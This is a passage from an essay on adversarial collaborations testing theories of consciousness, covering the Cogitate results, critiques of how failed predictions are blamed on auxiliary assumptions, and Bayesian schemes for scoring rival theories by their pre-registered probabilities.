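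Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The first results, released in June 2023, also helped settle a separate bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, later a supporter of integrated information theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years. Koch gave Chalmers the wine on stage, according to Nautilus.

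PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* recalls 2023 as a low point in the debate. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and complained that the experiment had not tested the theory's core ideas. The charge of pseudoscience was odd by Popper's criterion, since the theory's supporters had just exposed a prediction to refutation and seen it fail. But the complaint about the core ideas was serious. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, and suggests that the measurements may be a bigger problem than the theories.

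### How deep the failures went

Both theories have a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where in the brain to find it. Ferrante and colleagues say the cores are hard to test directly and they tested the proposals about the brain. They also foresaw that supporters might respond to bad results by revising those proposals and keeping the cores.

To derive the prediction about synchrony from phi, a supporter has to assume that the conscious network lies at the back of the cortex, that its connections stay active for as long as the experience lasts, that this activity appears as high-frequency synchrony, and that the chosen measure can detect it. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be at fault instead of phi. Supporters of the workspace theory have fewer ways to explain the missing burst, because the recordings were sensitive enough to detect one. They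 could say that the workspace updates somewhere other than the prefrontal cortex, or that people did not consciously register the blank screen. The first reply gives up a claim about the brain that they had defended for years, and the second needs its own test.

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, argues that the registration specified what would count as passing or failing, but not which part of a theory the result would count for or against. Supporters could then treat a pass as evidence for the whole theory and blame a failure on the measurement. Chis-Ciure calls this a "one-way evidential ratchet" and proposes a rule to prevent it. Under the proposed rule, a success supports a theory only as deeply as the matching failure would have counted against it, and scientists must record that depth before they see the data.

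The theory's structure may not provide the answer. Chis-Ciure reports that in 2024 Niccolò Negro judged all three of Cogitate's predictions rather peripheral. Two years later, Negro and colleagues drew integrated information theory as a network of claims and found that the prediction about synchrony scored highest of all the theory's predictions about the brain. Chis-Ciure thinks both judgements can be right, because a claim's position in a theory doesn't determine what a result implies about the other claims.

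Probabilities would determine it, if anybody had stated them. Suppose a supporter had said beforehand that lasting synchrony had a probability of 0.8 if the core of integrated information theory was true and 0.3 if it was false. The intracranial recordings gave Bayes factors between 1.15 and 4.9 in favour of no such synchrony. These compare synchrony with its absence, not one theory with another. At 4.9, the odds on the core would fall to about half of what they were:

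$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4.9}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 4.9} = \frac{1.78}{3.73} \approx 0.48$$

At 1.15 they would hardly move. Equally strong evidence *for* synchrony would have nearly doubled them. On these numbers the failure counts against the core, but only moderately. A supporter who claims that it doesn't count against the core at all must give synchrony the same probability whether or not the core is true, and then a success would not have supported the core either.

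### Scoring theories by their stated confidence

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose running such contests this way from the start. Each side turns its theory into a model that gives probabilities to the possible results. The experimenters then compare the models using Bayes factors and add up the evidence over several experiments. No single experiment has to be decisive, and a study that only slightly favours one theory still adds to the evidence.

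A group called INTREPID is applying the scheme to integrated information theory and two rivals. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) reviews and compares the theories. One rival, neurorepresentationalism, is among the theories that explain perception by the brain's predictions. The other holds that the contents of consciousness change only through *active inference*, which roughly means directing the eyes or attention to reduce the brain's uncertainty.

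Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe a test of this last idea. People stare at a central dot while a moving pattern makes a face at the edge of their vision seem to disappear. In some trials they then move their eyes to where the face was. In others they keep their eyes still and the display moves instead, replaying an earlier eye movement so that the eye receives the same images. If active inference matters, the face should reappear sooner when people move their own eyes. Robinson and colleagues say that finding no difference, or the opposite difference, would be strong evidence against the theory. But the experiment does not directly test the theory's central claim that consciousness *never* changes without active inference, because abolishing all active inference might make a person unconscious.

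The other two theories allow for an effect of eye movements but don't require it, so their supporters register their predictions with less confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of an earlier reappearance is 0.9 under the active inference theory and 0.6 under integrated information theory. If the face does reappear sooner, the odds of active inference relative to integrated information theory rise by a factor of 1.5, and if it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 4.

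*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes another of the group's experiments, designed mainly to test integrated information theory. The theory predicts that differences in the brain's connections will distort how space looks around the blind spot, even without neural activity there. When Robinson and colleagues published their protocol in December 2025, they were still collecting data, and they asked people not to judge the theories until all the experiments were finished.

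The scheme does what Chis-Ciure wants only if the registered probabilities apply to the right part of the theory, but they may instead reflect a supporter's feeling about a whole chain of auxiliary assumptions. The final score also compares only three theories and leaves out the catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. Robinson and colleagues accept that a theory outside the contest might make the same predictions as the winner.

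### What the parties can and cannot agree

PsyPost's article mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and a broader survey two years later that counted more than 200. Testing every pair of the 22 would take 231 collaborations. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) objects that each collaboration takes years and a lot of money, that nobody knows how to weigh their results against each other, and that supporters can revise their theories afterwards. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a revised theory can be tested again, and it inherits the old one's successes only if it keeps the parts those successes depended on. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test both of the theories Cogitate tested, in monkeys and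 mice.

The parties can agree in advance on what the theory predicts, which analysis counts and what result they will call a failure. They can also agree to treat certain auxiliary assumptions as true for the length of the test. Rubin (2025) discusses an approach of this kind, in which scientists temporarily accept that nothing else interfered, so that a failed replication logically refutes the theory. Rubin warns that this may be inconsistent, and the warning is fair, because agreeing to accept an assumption doesn't make it true. The parties may also still disagree about how probable each theory was to begin with. Kahneman, who invented adversarial collaborations to resolve disputes, said in *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds."

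Scientists would sometimes be right to keep a theory even after it failed a test they had agreed on in advance. Suppose physicists had agreed in 2010 that neutrinos arriving six standard deviations too early would refute special relativity. OPERA's result would have met that condition the following year, and they would have had to give up the theory because of a badly connected fibre. An agreement therefore has to allow for faults that nobody foresaw. To prevent this allowance from becoming an excuse, anyone who alleges a fault should have to demonstrate it with a separate test, as OPERA's team did when it used cosmic rays to check its clock.
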